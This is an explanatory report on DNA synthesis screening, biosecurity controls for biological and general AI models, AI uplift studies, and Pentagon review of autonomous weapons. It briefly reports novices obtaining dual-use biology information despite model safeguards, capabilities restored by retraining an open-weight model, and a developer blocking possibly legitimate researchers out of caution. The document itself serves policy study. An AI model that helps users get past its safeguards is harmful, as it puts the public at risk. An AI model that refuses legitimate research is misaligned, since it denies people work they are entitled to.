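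The White House issued the new national policy on November 5, 2026. It keeps the 50-letter length and the link to federal funding, but companies can no longer just declare that they comply. They must send each order to a screener that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. HHS will publish a list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. A researcher who buys elsewhere can lose funding and become ineligible for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against the whole institution, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

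As of early December 2026, most of this has yet to happen. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, and the 2023 guidance remains voluntary advice until then. No federal law requires companies to screen all their orders. But they can be liable for supplying certain sequences to someone without authorization, because the select agent rules cover some viral genomes and toxin genes, and export controls apply to foreign sales.

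The new policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, and about a quarter of American research on human pathogens is done without federal money. Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, would extend screening to the rest of the market. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) announced an open letter in which the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American DNA companies called for such a law. Industries rarely ask for regulation, but firms that screen currently compete with firms that save money by not screening. Britain has voluntary guidance, while the European Union is considering a law with fines of up to 5 percent of a company's annual global revenue.

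Reactions to the American policy were mostly favorable, with reservations. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reported that Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would have the money to carry out its role. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that scientists can alter DNA without ordering any, and wanted more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness.

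Others doubt that screening matters much, arguing that universities already oversee the laboratories that buy synthetic DNA and that making a working pathogen takes practical skill that people can't buy online. The need for skill is a serious objection, though Epstein and colleagues think language models may reduce it. Screening also costs little compared with a pandemic, so it could be worthwhile even if it stops very few people.

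### What the check depends on

Companies can screen DNA orders because customers must specify the full sequence before production starts, and the company has a list of dangerous sequences to compare it with. The product is physical, so the company can decline to ship it. Relatively few companies make gene-length DNA, so an agreement among them covers much of the supply.

Some of these conditions are weaker than they look. According to Mehta and Hopkins, the major providers commonly screened orders by 2024, but smaller ones did so inconsistently. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, the funders Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) say they want more than 80 percent of companies to screen both orders and customers by 2030. American buyers account for 30 to 40 percent of the world market, so foreign companies have a commercial reason to meet American standards. BGI, one of China's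 largest providers, already belongs to the consortium.

Benchtop synthesizers are harder to screen because users can make DNA without placing an order. The November policy requires new machines to refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorized, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST verifies. The government encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange the many machines already in laboratories but does not require it.

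Even with good screening software, companies still have to judge the customer. In a 2024 test, 36 of 38 companies supplied DNA from which somebody could have reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus, a select agent. The consortium called the study misleading because the companies knew that the orders came from prominent laboratories at MIT. The objection is fair, since such laboratories have good reasons to order unusual DNA. The test is therefore poor evidence of how the companies would have treated an unfamiliar customer.

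DNA synthesis is a general method, but orders are still screened against a list of specific agents. In 2010 HHS asked companies to look for sequences from select agents and, for foreign orders, from organisms and toxins under export control. With a list, companies didn't have to decide what was dangerous. It would also have been odd to restrict the DNA of an organism that people could freely buy. Scientists had no good alternative, because a National Academies study that year concluded that nobody could predict from a sequence alone whether an organism would cause disease.

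Later rules partly shifted from screening for named organisms to screening for what a sequence does. The 2023 guidance extended to any sequence that contributes to disease or toxicity, even from an unregulated organism, but HHS admitted that a full database of such sequences might not exist yet. In September 2024 OSTP narrowed its framework so that companies no longer had to flag every sequence unique to a listed agent, only those known to help it cause harm. This is sensible because many of a dangerous bacterium's genes have routine functions unrelated to disease. NIST will now maintain both the list of concerning sequences and the algorithm for identifying them.

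AI protein design has exposed gaps in sequence matching, and providers have updated their tools in response, Epstein and colleagues report.

A screening list also can't be as open as the select agent list. Scientists need to know which organisms they must register, but a complete public database of dangerous sequences could guide an attacker. SecureDNA, a free screening system that began at MIT, encrypts both the customer's order and the database before comparing them. Monrad and colleagues want policies to leave some uncertainty about which companies might let a bad order through.

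### Readable requests to an AI model

A company that hosts an AI model can likewise check requests, because it receives each one in readable form before the model answers, but open-weight models have no such checkpoint. The National Academies' *Strategic Report on Research and Development in Biotechnology for Defense Innovation* (2025) recommends customer checks for access to AI models in defense biotechnology, alongside DNA screening.

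A DNA order specifies the product completely, and a match with a known pathogen greatly narrows the reasons for wanting it. The purpose of a plain-language request to an AI model is harder to infer. An officer who asks a model to rank a town's buildings by how many people enter them each day could be planning food deliveries or an airstrike, and a list of dangerous phrases could not separate the two because the wording could be identical. DNA companies deal with remaining doubts about purpose by checking the customer, but that helps much less when the customer is a country's own armed forces, whose identity is not in question.

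## Biosecurity rules applied to AI models

Biosecurity researchers have tried to apply lessons from pathogen research to AI. Their proposals work best for models trained on biological data, because building one is much like running an experiment that a government might already review. The proposals are harder to apply to general-purpose chatbots that can also answer biology questions.

### Biological models and language models

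A biological AI model learns from data such as DNA sequences, protein structures and laboratory measurements. EVEScape, for example, predicts which mutations would help a virus evade the immune system. ESM3 designs new proteins, and Evo 2 can design genomes up to the size of a bacterium's. A general language model such as Claude learns mostly from text on many subjects, including biology textbooks, papers and websites.

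Some biological models, such as EVEScape, do one job, while others, such as Evo 2, are foundation models that scientists can adapt to many tasks within biology. Both types can be dual-use. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* (Hanke, Rath and colleagues, 2026) notes that a model that designs antibodies against influenza could also help someone make a virus bind better to human cells. It cites an analysis of more than 1,100 biological models, fewer than 1.5 percent of which had any safeguards against misuse. Most of the developers are academics, who often publish the weights. When Hanke and colleagues wrote in June 2026, no binding rules required safeguards.

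Developers increasingly combine biological models with language models. A scientist can describe a protein in plain English, and a language model will run the design software and explain the output. An automated laboratory can then make and test the design and feed the results back for another round. Pannu and colleagues expect such combinations to let less experienced researchers use powerful tools. They noted in 2025 that no study had measured how combining models changes the risk. A chatbot that does badly on a biology test on its own could still make a biological model without safeguards much easier to use.

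### Capabilities instead of pathogens

Pannu and colleagues want governments and developers to test biological models for "capabilities of concern", meaning abilities that could lead to serious public harm. For instance, a tester would check whether a model can design a more contagious virus, rather than what it can do with each virus on a list.

The AI capabilities of concern come from the two categories in the 2024 US policy on dangerous biological research. For each harmful effect in Category 1, such as greater virulence, the AI capability is designing or predicting that change on a computer. For Category 2, which concerns potential pandemic pathogens, the capabilities also include guiding someone through the laboratory work or helping them obtain materials. A chatbot is more likely than a protein model to give that kind of help.

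Pannu and colleagues would test for Category 2 first because a contagious pathogen can keep spreading around the world, while the harm from a toxin or a germ that doesn't spread is limited, even if it kills many people. They accept that this departs from ordinary laboratory safety, which focuses more on common accidents. Testing a model for every conceivable biological harm would take too much effort, and they want restrictions to affect as little research as possible.

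Each test would have a threshold, fixed in advance, and a consequence for crossing it, such as removing data, limiting access to approved users or submitting the model for government review. Testers can put written questions to a language model, but they need to give a genome model a computational task. The developers of Evo 2 adapted an existing test of protein predictions for this purpose. Nobody can be sure that a design works without making it in a laboratory, which could cause an accident, so the US government has asked for tests that use safer stand-ins.

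These tests were mostly a precaution when the proposal appeared. Scientists had fully demonstrated only one of the capabilities that Pannu and colleagues gave as examples, the design of viral variants that evade immunity. The categories are also very general, so somebody still has to decide, for example, how much better at predicting virulence a model must be before it counts as dangerous. Several companies keep their tests secret to avoid helping attackers, so outsiders can't easily compare the thresholds they choose.

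Hanke, Pannu and colleagues would review some biological models before anyone trains them. They would require a review if the developers could reasonably expect a capability of concern or planned to use sensitive pathogen data. Reviewers would weigh the risks against the benefits and could recommend leaving out some data, restricting access or, as a last resort, not building the model. Such early review is feasible for a model like EVEScape because its developers know from the beginning what it is for. General-purpose models develop dangerous abilities that nobody intended, so Hanke and colleagues accept testing after training as the main approach for those models. They also concede that foundation models for biology are harder to judge in advance than narrow ones.

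### Biosecurity Data Levels

Another approach is to control the training data for biological models. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) sorts biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels by how much it would help a model acquire a capability of concern.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not covered below, which is the vast majority of biology | No restrictions |
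| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with logs |
| 2 | Traits such as host range, in virus families that could cause animal pandemics | Verified identity |
| 3 | Traits such as transmissibility, in virus families likely to infect people | Approval of the intended use |
| 4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than their natural forms | Screening before access |

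At the top two levels, scientists would send their code to a secure computer that holds the data, and staff would check the results before releasing them. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, which would cover both private and federally funded laboratories. Bloomfield and colleagues want the rules to name data types and virus families precisely, because under earlier policies scientists had to guess what an experiment could be "reasonably anticipated" to produce. Scientists would get decisions by a guaranteed deadline and could appeal them.

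Tests of two models suggest that data controls could work. ESM3 did worse on virus-related tests when its developers left viral proteins out of the training data. Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect complex organisms, and the model predicted the effects of mutations on human viruses poorly. But when some of Bloomfield's coauthors trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect people, it got better at these tasks. They could do this because Evo 2 has open weights and the sequences already existed. The proposal covers only newly created data, so it would not stop others from doing the same.

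The levels also rest on the assumption that measurements of how viruses behave are especially valuable for training. Some models already predict a virus's fitness from its sequence alone. Bloomfield and colleagues say they would have to revise the levels if models could generalize well enough from sequences.

Data controls fit biological models better than language models because the most sensitive biological data is expensive to produce. Researchers have to measure a mutation's effects in a laboratory, so a regulator can reach them before they publish the data. Language models learn from a vast amount of public text, and nobody could now sort the scientific literature into levels and withdraw the dangerous parts. Pannu has said that the concern isn't about off-the-shelf versions of ChatGPT and Claude, according to Briefly's *The narrow slice of data that worries biosecurity experts*.

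Restrictions could slow urgent work. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post from the University of Virginia, suggests that much early coronavirus research might have fallen into restricted levels, including studies of how the virus's mutations affected its entry into cells. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. That is reasonable if officials act within days, but the most useful research may begin before they recognize an outbreak as significant.

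### Computing thresholds in the 2023 order

President Biden's October 2023 order on AI, which also tied DNA screening to research grants, required companies to report a model to the government if its training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (Federal Register, 2023). The threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³, for models trained primarily on biological sequences. Companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected the weights, and the results of safety tests, including tests of whether the model made it easier for non-state actors to obtain biological weapons. They did not need permission to train or release a model.

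The order gave no reason for the lower threshold, but it was probably set because biological models are smaller. They don't have to learn English, law and programming, so they can become very good at biology with far less computation than a chatbot needs. A single threshold of 10²⁶ would have missed the leading biological models. Pannu and colleagues note that developers have since built biological models that exceed 10²³, including ESM3 and Evo 2.

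Computation is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger. A small model built to predict how viruses evade immunity could fall below a threshold that a huge model of harmless plant proteins could exceed. The Commerce Department was supposed to replace both numbers with more detailed criteria and keep those criteria up to date. The Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025, which ended the reporting requirement.

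### The benefits that dual-use rules can miss

All these proposals start from the risk. In *Governance strategies for biological AI*, Lu and Lewis argue that the dual-use framing encourages policymakers to limit the worst harms while losing as few benefits as possible, when they should also be pursuing the benefits. For example, companies have little incentive to look for new antibiotics or treatments for very rare diseases, so Lu and Lewis want governments to fund AI research on them. They also want governments to provide shared safety tests, because small developers struggle to make their own.

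Hanke and colleagues partly answer this criticism by giving benefits a separate review, but they admit that life scientists have few established ways to measure benefits. Reviewers also can approve or change only the projects proposed to them. If nobody applies to work on a neglected disease, careful review won't help, so there is still a case for public investment even if the safety rules are good.

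### What general models add in biology

In February 2025, researchers wrote in The Decoder's *Chatbots won't help anyone make weapons of mass destruction* that specialized biological tools were a more genuine concern than chatbots. Experiments since then have given mixed results, depending largely on whether people worked at a computer or in a laboratory.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest laboratory trial. In it, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus common in gene therapy as a stand-in. Of these, 76 had only the internet, and the other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off. Four people with models completed the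 three core tasks, compared with five without.

The models may still have helped a little. Among people who had them, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of those who did not, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that models made success less likely, to 2.62. Far fewer people finished than the researchers had planned, so the trial was too small to detect a moderate effect. It also left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory.

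*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. In the group with models, 60 people requested materials for a DNA assembly task, but only 29 used the right pieces and method, and 12 of them succeeded. Many of the others had failed at a step that required no manual skill, and the models had often given them bad advice. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes, so a repeat of the trial could well find a larger effect.

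*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet, with a plausible range of 2.63 to 6.87. The study gave eight sets of problems to 57 novices. Ten had no science background and answered written questions. The other 47 had scientific training, could program, and took on longer tasks. Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, though the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Models working alone often did better than the novices using them. Almost 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards.

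Together, these studies suggest that by mid-2025 models had removed much of the knowledge barrier but not the practical one. It is uncertain how long the practical barrier will last. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that it is already a weak defense, because the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills.

There is less public evidence about newer models. The developer of the Beam model ran a small trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, with help from either Beam or a rival model, Kimi K3. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports no statistically significant difference between the two groups and concludes that neither model gives novices material help. That conclusion is harder to accept than the finding of no difference, because comparing two models mainly shows whether one is more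 useful than the other.

According to *BioTIER* (2026), Anthropic has protections on Claude Opus 4.8 because the model could plausibly help people with basic training pursue known biological weapons, but the model has not reached the company's higher threshold, which concerns experts and new weapons. Google placed Gemini 3 Pro above the level that triggers an alert but below its critical level. In September 2026, WDBO reported, Anthropic said its 2025 models had been well below the point where they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but it could not "make that same assurance" about its current ones. The company now restricts a wide range of dual-use biology questions.

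### Five ways the life-science rules may fail for AI

The select agent program relies on controlling physical samples, which has no equivalent for an open-weight model because anyone can copy the weights at almost no cost. The developer can't recall the copies or add safeguards to them, and users can restore what the developer left out with further training. Nobody could recall the published H5N1 papers either, but their readers still needed expertise to use them, and a model supplies some of it. The rules work much better for a hosted model whose developer keeps the weights secure. Even with open weights, someone who wants to turn a design into a virus still needs DNA, and the supplier can screen the order.

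Reviewers of an experiment can read a proposal and question the scientists, but a general-purpose chatbot has no single purpose to review, since its purpose becomes apparent only when someone prompts it. Narrow models are easier to review, but they can also be repurposed. Lu and Lewis describe how researchers took MegaSyn, a drug-discovery model that normally avoids toxic molecules, and changed it to seek them out, generating more than 40,000 candidates. Those researchers had to alter the model, whereas the user of a general model only has to type a different request.

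Companies can try to judge purpose from the requests themselves. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* says that Anthropic described five cases of dual-use biological research in its September report, and that it banned accounts and strengthened its safeguards in response. But vaccine research can look a lot like weapons research. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* says the company told reporters it had erred on the side of caution, so some of the people it stopped may have been doing legitimate work.

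Developers discover many of a general model's capabilities after training, while research rules expect scientists to describe their work beforehand. Biology experiments can also produce unexpected results, as the mousepox study did, and the July 2026 policy requires scientists to stop and report them. Similarly, AI developers can test a finished model and hold it back if it crosses a threshold. This part of the life-science approach can therefore apply to AI, with the main review moved from before the work to before release. It is less reliable for AI because a test can miss an ability that better prompts or new tools bring out later. The novices in Zhang's study often got less from the models than the models could do alone, and a more skilled user might get more. Developers therefore need to repeat the tests after release, which helps only if they can still change or withdraw the model.

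No outside institution reviews each use of a model. A university committee can examine a few hundred projects, but not every question that people put to a chatbot. The company hosting a model can screen requests with software, as DNA companies screen orders, at least for a limited subject such as dangerous biology. But then the company decides what its own paying customers may do. Bloomfield and colleagues want a neutral body to enforce their data rules for a similar reason, because research funders and universities have overseen work in which they had a stake. An outside body could audit a company's screening without reading every request.

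The hardest problem arises in defense, where the state is the customer. Governments have agreed never to acquire biological weapons, so a company can refuse to help anyone make one, and an army has no lawful reason to object. This prohibition applies unchanged to AI. Most other military work has no equivalent ban. An army may lawfully choose targets, intercept communications and plan attacks within certain limits, so a developer that wants to prohibit some of this can't point to a ban the customer has already accepted.

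The usual means of enforcement are also weaker for military AI. American rules on risky experiments work mainly by threatening to withdraw federal money, a threat that carries less weight when a defense ministry funds the work. The 2023 order's planned guidelines for safety testing exempted AI that is part of a national security system. A military can still borrow biosecurity methods, such as testing for capabilities and allowing only trained staff to use a model, but it would have to apply them to itself. The life sciences also offer little guidance on which lawful military uses of a model should be off limits.

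## The Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons

The Pentagon already reviews some of its weapons in stages, much as the July 2026 biology policy has experts review risky experiments. Since 2012, Directive 3000.09 has required senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), suits weapons that do one job but doesn't cover most of the military's current uses of general-purpose models.

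### What the directive covers

Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets by itself, even if somebody is watching and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group but a model of tank is not, so a missile sent to find and destroy any tank of a certain model is autonomous.

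Some cases are harder to classify. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation scouts had seen 20 minutes earlier. If the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, it is unclear whether the drones may hunt them individually.

The directive covers lethal and non-lethal weapons but exempts cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles, unguided munitions, munitions that a person steers by hand, mines and anything that is not a weapon system. It applies only to the Defense Department. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that it does not cover the CIA, which has played an active role in using armed drones.

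CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explains that the directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human "in the loop" to approve each attack, though people often assume that it does. Just Security knew of no reports that the US military had deployed a fully autonomous weapon for offense, but the department has not directly denied doing so.

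Three kinds of weapon do not need senior approval: semi-autonomous weapons; supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by firing at incoming objects; and systems that use only non-lethal, non-physical force against objects. Whether a weapon is exempt depends as much on its intended use as on its technology. Anduril's Altius drones can carry out a whole mission alone, but the company's CEO said in 2023 that an operator still decides whether to attack, so in practice they are semi-autonomous. A commander who wanted to remove that step would first need senior approval.

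### Two approvals and the tests between them

An autonomous weapon outside the exemptions goes through these steps:

1. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering review the design with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check that it limits attacks to a time and area that fit the commander's intentions, accounts for risks to anyone who is not a target, and comes with a test plan.
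2. Engineers and testers check the hardware and software, then try the weapon in realistic conditions against an opponent who adapts. They also look for behavior that nobody expected.
3. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research, and the three officials review the results. They confirm that trained operators can understand the weapon and switch it off, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it misbehaves.
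4. After fielding, the military monitors the weapon and tests any changes. If its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or likely enemy countermeasures become substantially different from what officials approved, it needs both approvals again.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need. Human Rights Watch wanted the department to limit these waivers and make its reviews transparent. Congress later included a provision on autonomous weapons waivers in the fiscal 2026 defense act, according to LawAI's *AI Governance in the FY26 NDAA*.

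Most of the Pentagon's process for reviewing autonomous weapons dates from 2012. The 2023 revision added a flowchart, ethical principles for AI and a working group to help officials through the reviews. Experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that the revision made an unclear process usable without imposing major new limits.

Every weapon under the directive, including semi-autonomous weapons, must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define the phrase or require a person to control the weapon constantly, and an officer who decides where and when to launch it may be exercising judgment. Some related requirements are more concrete. For example, a weapon that can't complete an attack within its limits must stop or ask an operator for further input.

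### Legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, separately requires member states to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Government lawyers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes needless suffering and whether soldiers can direct it at military targets. They judge it by its normal expected use, because soldiers could misuse almost any weapon. Each state reviews its own weapons, usually in private, and no international body checks the results.

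The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, so it has no treaty obligation under Article 36. The Pentagon has nevertheless conducted legal reviews of weapons since the 1970s. Under Directive 3000.09, lawyers complete a preliminary review before the first senior approval and a full one before the second. Semi-autonomous weapons also need a legal review, as do modifications to either kind. The lawyers must consider all applicable domestic and international law, especially the law of war.

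The standard of normal expected use is workable for a missile but much less helpful for a chatbot that one officer uses for payroll and another uses to plan an airstrike. Lawyers also disagree about whether planning software is a means or method of warfare. If it isn't, Article 36 does not require a review.

### Testing a missile seeker

A seeker is the part of a missile that finds the target. Suppose engineers have trained one to recognize three types of enemy vehicle in daylight over open desert. Because the seeker looks for types of vehicle, the missile is autonomous under the directive and needs both senior approvals. Testers count a failure whenever the seeker selects anything other than one of those vehicles. They run *n* independent trials and see no failures.

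That does not prove the failure rate is zero, but it does limit how high the rate could plausibly be. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that a single trial goes well is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all *n* go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The testers want the value of *p* at which a perfect run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This is the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate, because any higher rate would make a perfect run even less likely.

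After 3,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is just under 1 in 1,000. One failure would raise it to about 1 in 630, and the testers would then need roughly 4,700 trials in total, with no further failures, to get back to 1 in 1,000. The trials also have to be independent, so 3,000 video frames of the same convoy are closer to one trial than to 3,000.

The bound applies only to the conditions in the test. Suppose the military also wants to use the missile in four kinds of terrain and five kinds of weather. With three vehicle types, that makes 60 combinations. If testers spread 3,000 trials evenly among them, each combination gets 50, and 50 trials without a failure only show that the failure rate is below about 6 percent. Supporting a bound of 1 in 1,000 for each combination would take 180,000 trials. Simulation can make that many trials affordable if it is realistic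 enough.

An enemy makes the problem harder by looking for conditions in which the seeker fails. If a cheap decoy fools the seeker, the enemy will use decoys everywhere, and its average performance in ordinary desert scenes will be badly misleading. The directive therefore requires tests against an adaptive opponent and a new review when expected countermeasures change substantially. Its limits on time and area also help keep the missile in tested conditions.

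### What is missing for a general-purpose model

This method needs a bounded set of tasks and inputs. Testers can sample desert scenes because they know roughly what the seeker will encounter, but they have no comparable way to sample everything officers might ask a general-purpose model. Three thousand good summaries of supply reports are little evidence of how well the model would plan a raid. Testers would also have to decide what counts as a failure in a plan or a summary.

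The Pentagon's AI principles, which the directive repeats, require its AI to have "explicit, well-defined uses" and call for testing within those uses. A missile seeker can easily meet that standard, but a chatbot on GenAI.mil probably can't unless the department defines its uses so broadly that the principle loses most of its meaning.

The method also requires the system to stay the same after testing. Developers often replace their models, and the company hosting a model can change its filters or standing instructions. A user can connect the model to new software or sources of information. Any of these changes may alter the answers, in which case the earlier trials no longer show how the current system behaves. Testers can rerun the same 3,000 scenes after an update to the seeker. They can also rerun a fixed set of questions on a general model, but the results cover only those questions.

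A buyer can partly solve this problem by freezing the model's version, but it then goes without improvements and has to wait for security fixes. If the buyer also restricts the model to naming three vehicle types, it has in effect built a narrow system, and the calculation works again. If the military wanted a general model to choose targets in unfamiliar situations, the directive would apply in full, but reviewers would struggle to get the evidence the directive requires. Anthropic has argued that frontier models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and it would be very hard to show otherwise without a defined task.

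### Uses outside the directive

Most military uses of general-purpose models never reach the senior reviewers. Suppose an analyst gives a model several hundred intelligence reports and asks which buildings an enemy unit is using. A planner then asks it to rank the buildings and match each one with an aircraft and a bomb. The commander approves the plan, and pilots drop the bombs on the planned coordinates. This use would not go to the senior reviewers because no weapon selected a target, even though the model influenced every part of the attack.

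The model in this example is not a weapon system, so the directive exempts it. If engineers built the same ranking function into a weapon, the directive would apply, but the weapon would count as semi-autonomous as long as an operator chose the targets. It would need testing and legal review but no senior approval. The law of war applies to the attack in either case, and the commander remains responsible for it. But the directive does not require anyone to test the planning model before the commander relies on it.

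This gap matters because militaries already use AI for such work. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, said the Pentagon had used many AI tools to plan strikes in the Iran war. Clark noted that many specialists check one another's work in traditional planning, but that it is almost impossible to see how an AI system reached its decision. The commander's approval is a weaker safeguard if the commander can't tell why the model left something out.

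AI agents may make the directive's categories even less useful. Scale AI uses the term "agentic warfare" for systems that plan, test and carry out actions in several steps. Just Security finds it unclear where these systems would fit under the directive, and suggests autonomy may eventually lie mainly in the network connecting the weapons.

### A vague rule that the department can change

Critics of the directive want Congress to write limits on military AI into law. ARI (2026), an advocacy group, told the armed services committees that the directive does not define "appropriate levels" and that the department can rewrite it at any time without a vote in Congress. The fiscal 2024 defense act requires the department only to notify Congress of changes. Human Rights Watch wants a national law and an international treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others.

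The government has defended the vague wording as deliberate. In a 2016 statement cited by Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations said that the right level of human judgment depends on the environment a weapon operates in. A ship's crew may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, so requiring approval for every shot could get them killed, while an officer planning a strike on a building may have hours. A single detailed rule would probably be too strict for the crew or too loose for the officer.

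That is a good reason for flexible wording, but it doesn't justify letting the department change the whole process alone. Congress could leave the required level of judgment open and still put the two approvals, the tests and the record-keeping into law. But laws are slow to change. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general who favors oversight by Congress, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the challenge would be loosening restrictions quickly enough as the technology improves.

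In mid-2026 a White House memorandum ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days. That period was still running in late July, so it ended by late October. The department appears not to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text remains the public one. The memorandum's stated aim is to "responsibly accelerate" the use of AI in intelligence and warfare, so an update could loosen some requirements as well as clarify them.

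### The 2026 bills

Several members of Congress, mostly Democrats, introduced bills on military AI in June 2026. They differ in how far they extend beyond weapons.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* would do the most to close the gap around planning. A very senior official would have to approve any "high-consequence" military use of AI in advance, including recommending targets for lethal attacks. The official would need test results, a legal review and a written account of the intended missions and known weaknesses. Congress would normally get 15 days' notice before the first use in each category. This could work for a general-purpose model because each sensitive use would get its own review, but someone would still have to notice when an everyday chatbot was being used to recommend targets.

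Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* would keep the focus on weapons but extend senior review to many semi-autonomous ones that use AI to recommend targets. It would make a named commander accountable for each attack or class of attacks. It would also bar drones that lose contact with their operators from choosing new targets.

Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* would apply its general requirements to every military "artificial intelligence capability" as well as to autonomous weapons. Operators would have to be able to supervise the use of force and stop it, although the bill qualifies this with "when appropriate given system design". The Pentagon's director of operational testing would have to certify any weapon that could choose and attack targets without supervision. Testers would have to repeat their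 work after any significant software update. This requirement is sensible, but it would be demanding for a model whose developer updates it often.

Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced a fourth bill on June 8. *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2026) describes it as a framework for adopting AI rapidly while prioritizing safety and the rule of law. The bill would require human oversight and a manual override "until AI systems achieve a reliability threshold", according to *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* (Axios, 2026). The threshold for a seeker could be a failure rate in stated conditions, but for a general-purpose model somebody would first have to decide which task the threshold applied to.

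The Senate Armed Services Committee largely adopted the Coons-Reed language, along with substantial parts of Kelly's bill, in its draft of the annual defense policy act for fiscal 2027. The committee approved the draft on June 10 by 18 votes to 9, Breaking Defense (2026) reported. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) sets out its main provisions. The draft would:

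- write the directive's review process and its standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law
- require designs that let operators supervise a system, intervene and take manual control if it fails
- require records of how a system selected its targets
- set up a central store of reports on failures and near misses
- ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon

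The draft also urges the department to "maximize uses" of these technologies, so the committee wanted more military AI as well as more rules. The committee did not adopt Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), the draft would bar the military from using AI to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States. But the Arms Control Association found the draft's protections against domestic surveillance less specific than those in rival bills.

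Enforcement would depend heavily on the director of operational testing, who would check that systems work as expected in realistic conditions. The Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. If the office couldn't afford enough testers, the legal duty to test would be much less effective.

The House Armed Services Committee's version addressed planning more directly. It would have the Pentagon write or revise guidelines for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force. This would include systems for operational planning, developing targets and matching weapons to them. Clark called it a "big change", and it would bring the planning model in the earlier example under the department's policy. But the Pentagon would still write the guidelines, so the House approach would limit its control over its own rules less.

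By October the full House had passed its bill, but the Senate was still working from its committee's version. A Senate attempt to begin debate had failed in July. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the two texts. Negotiators from both chambers then produced the compromise text of December 8, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

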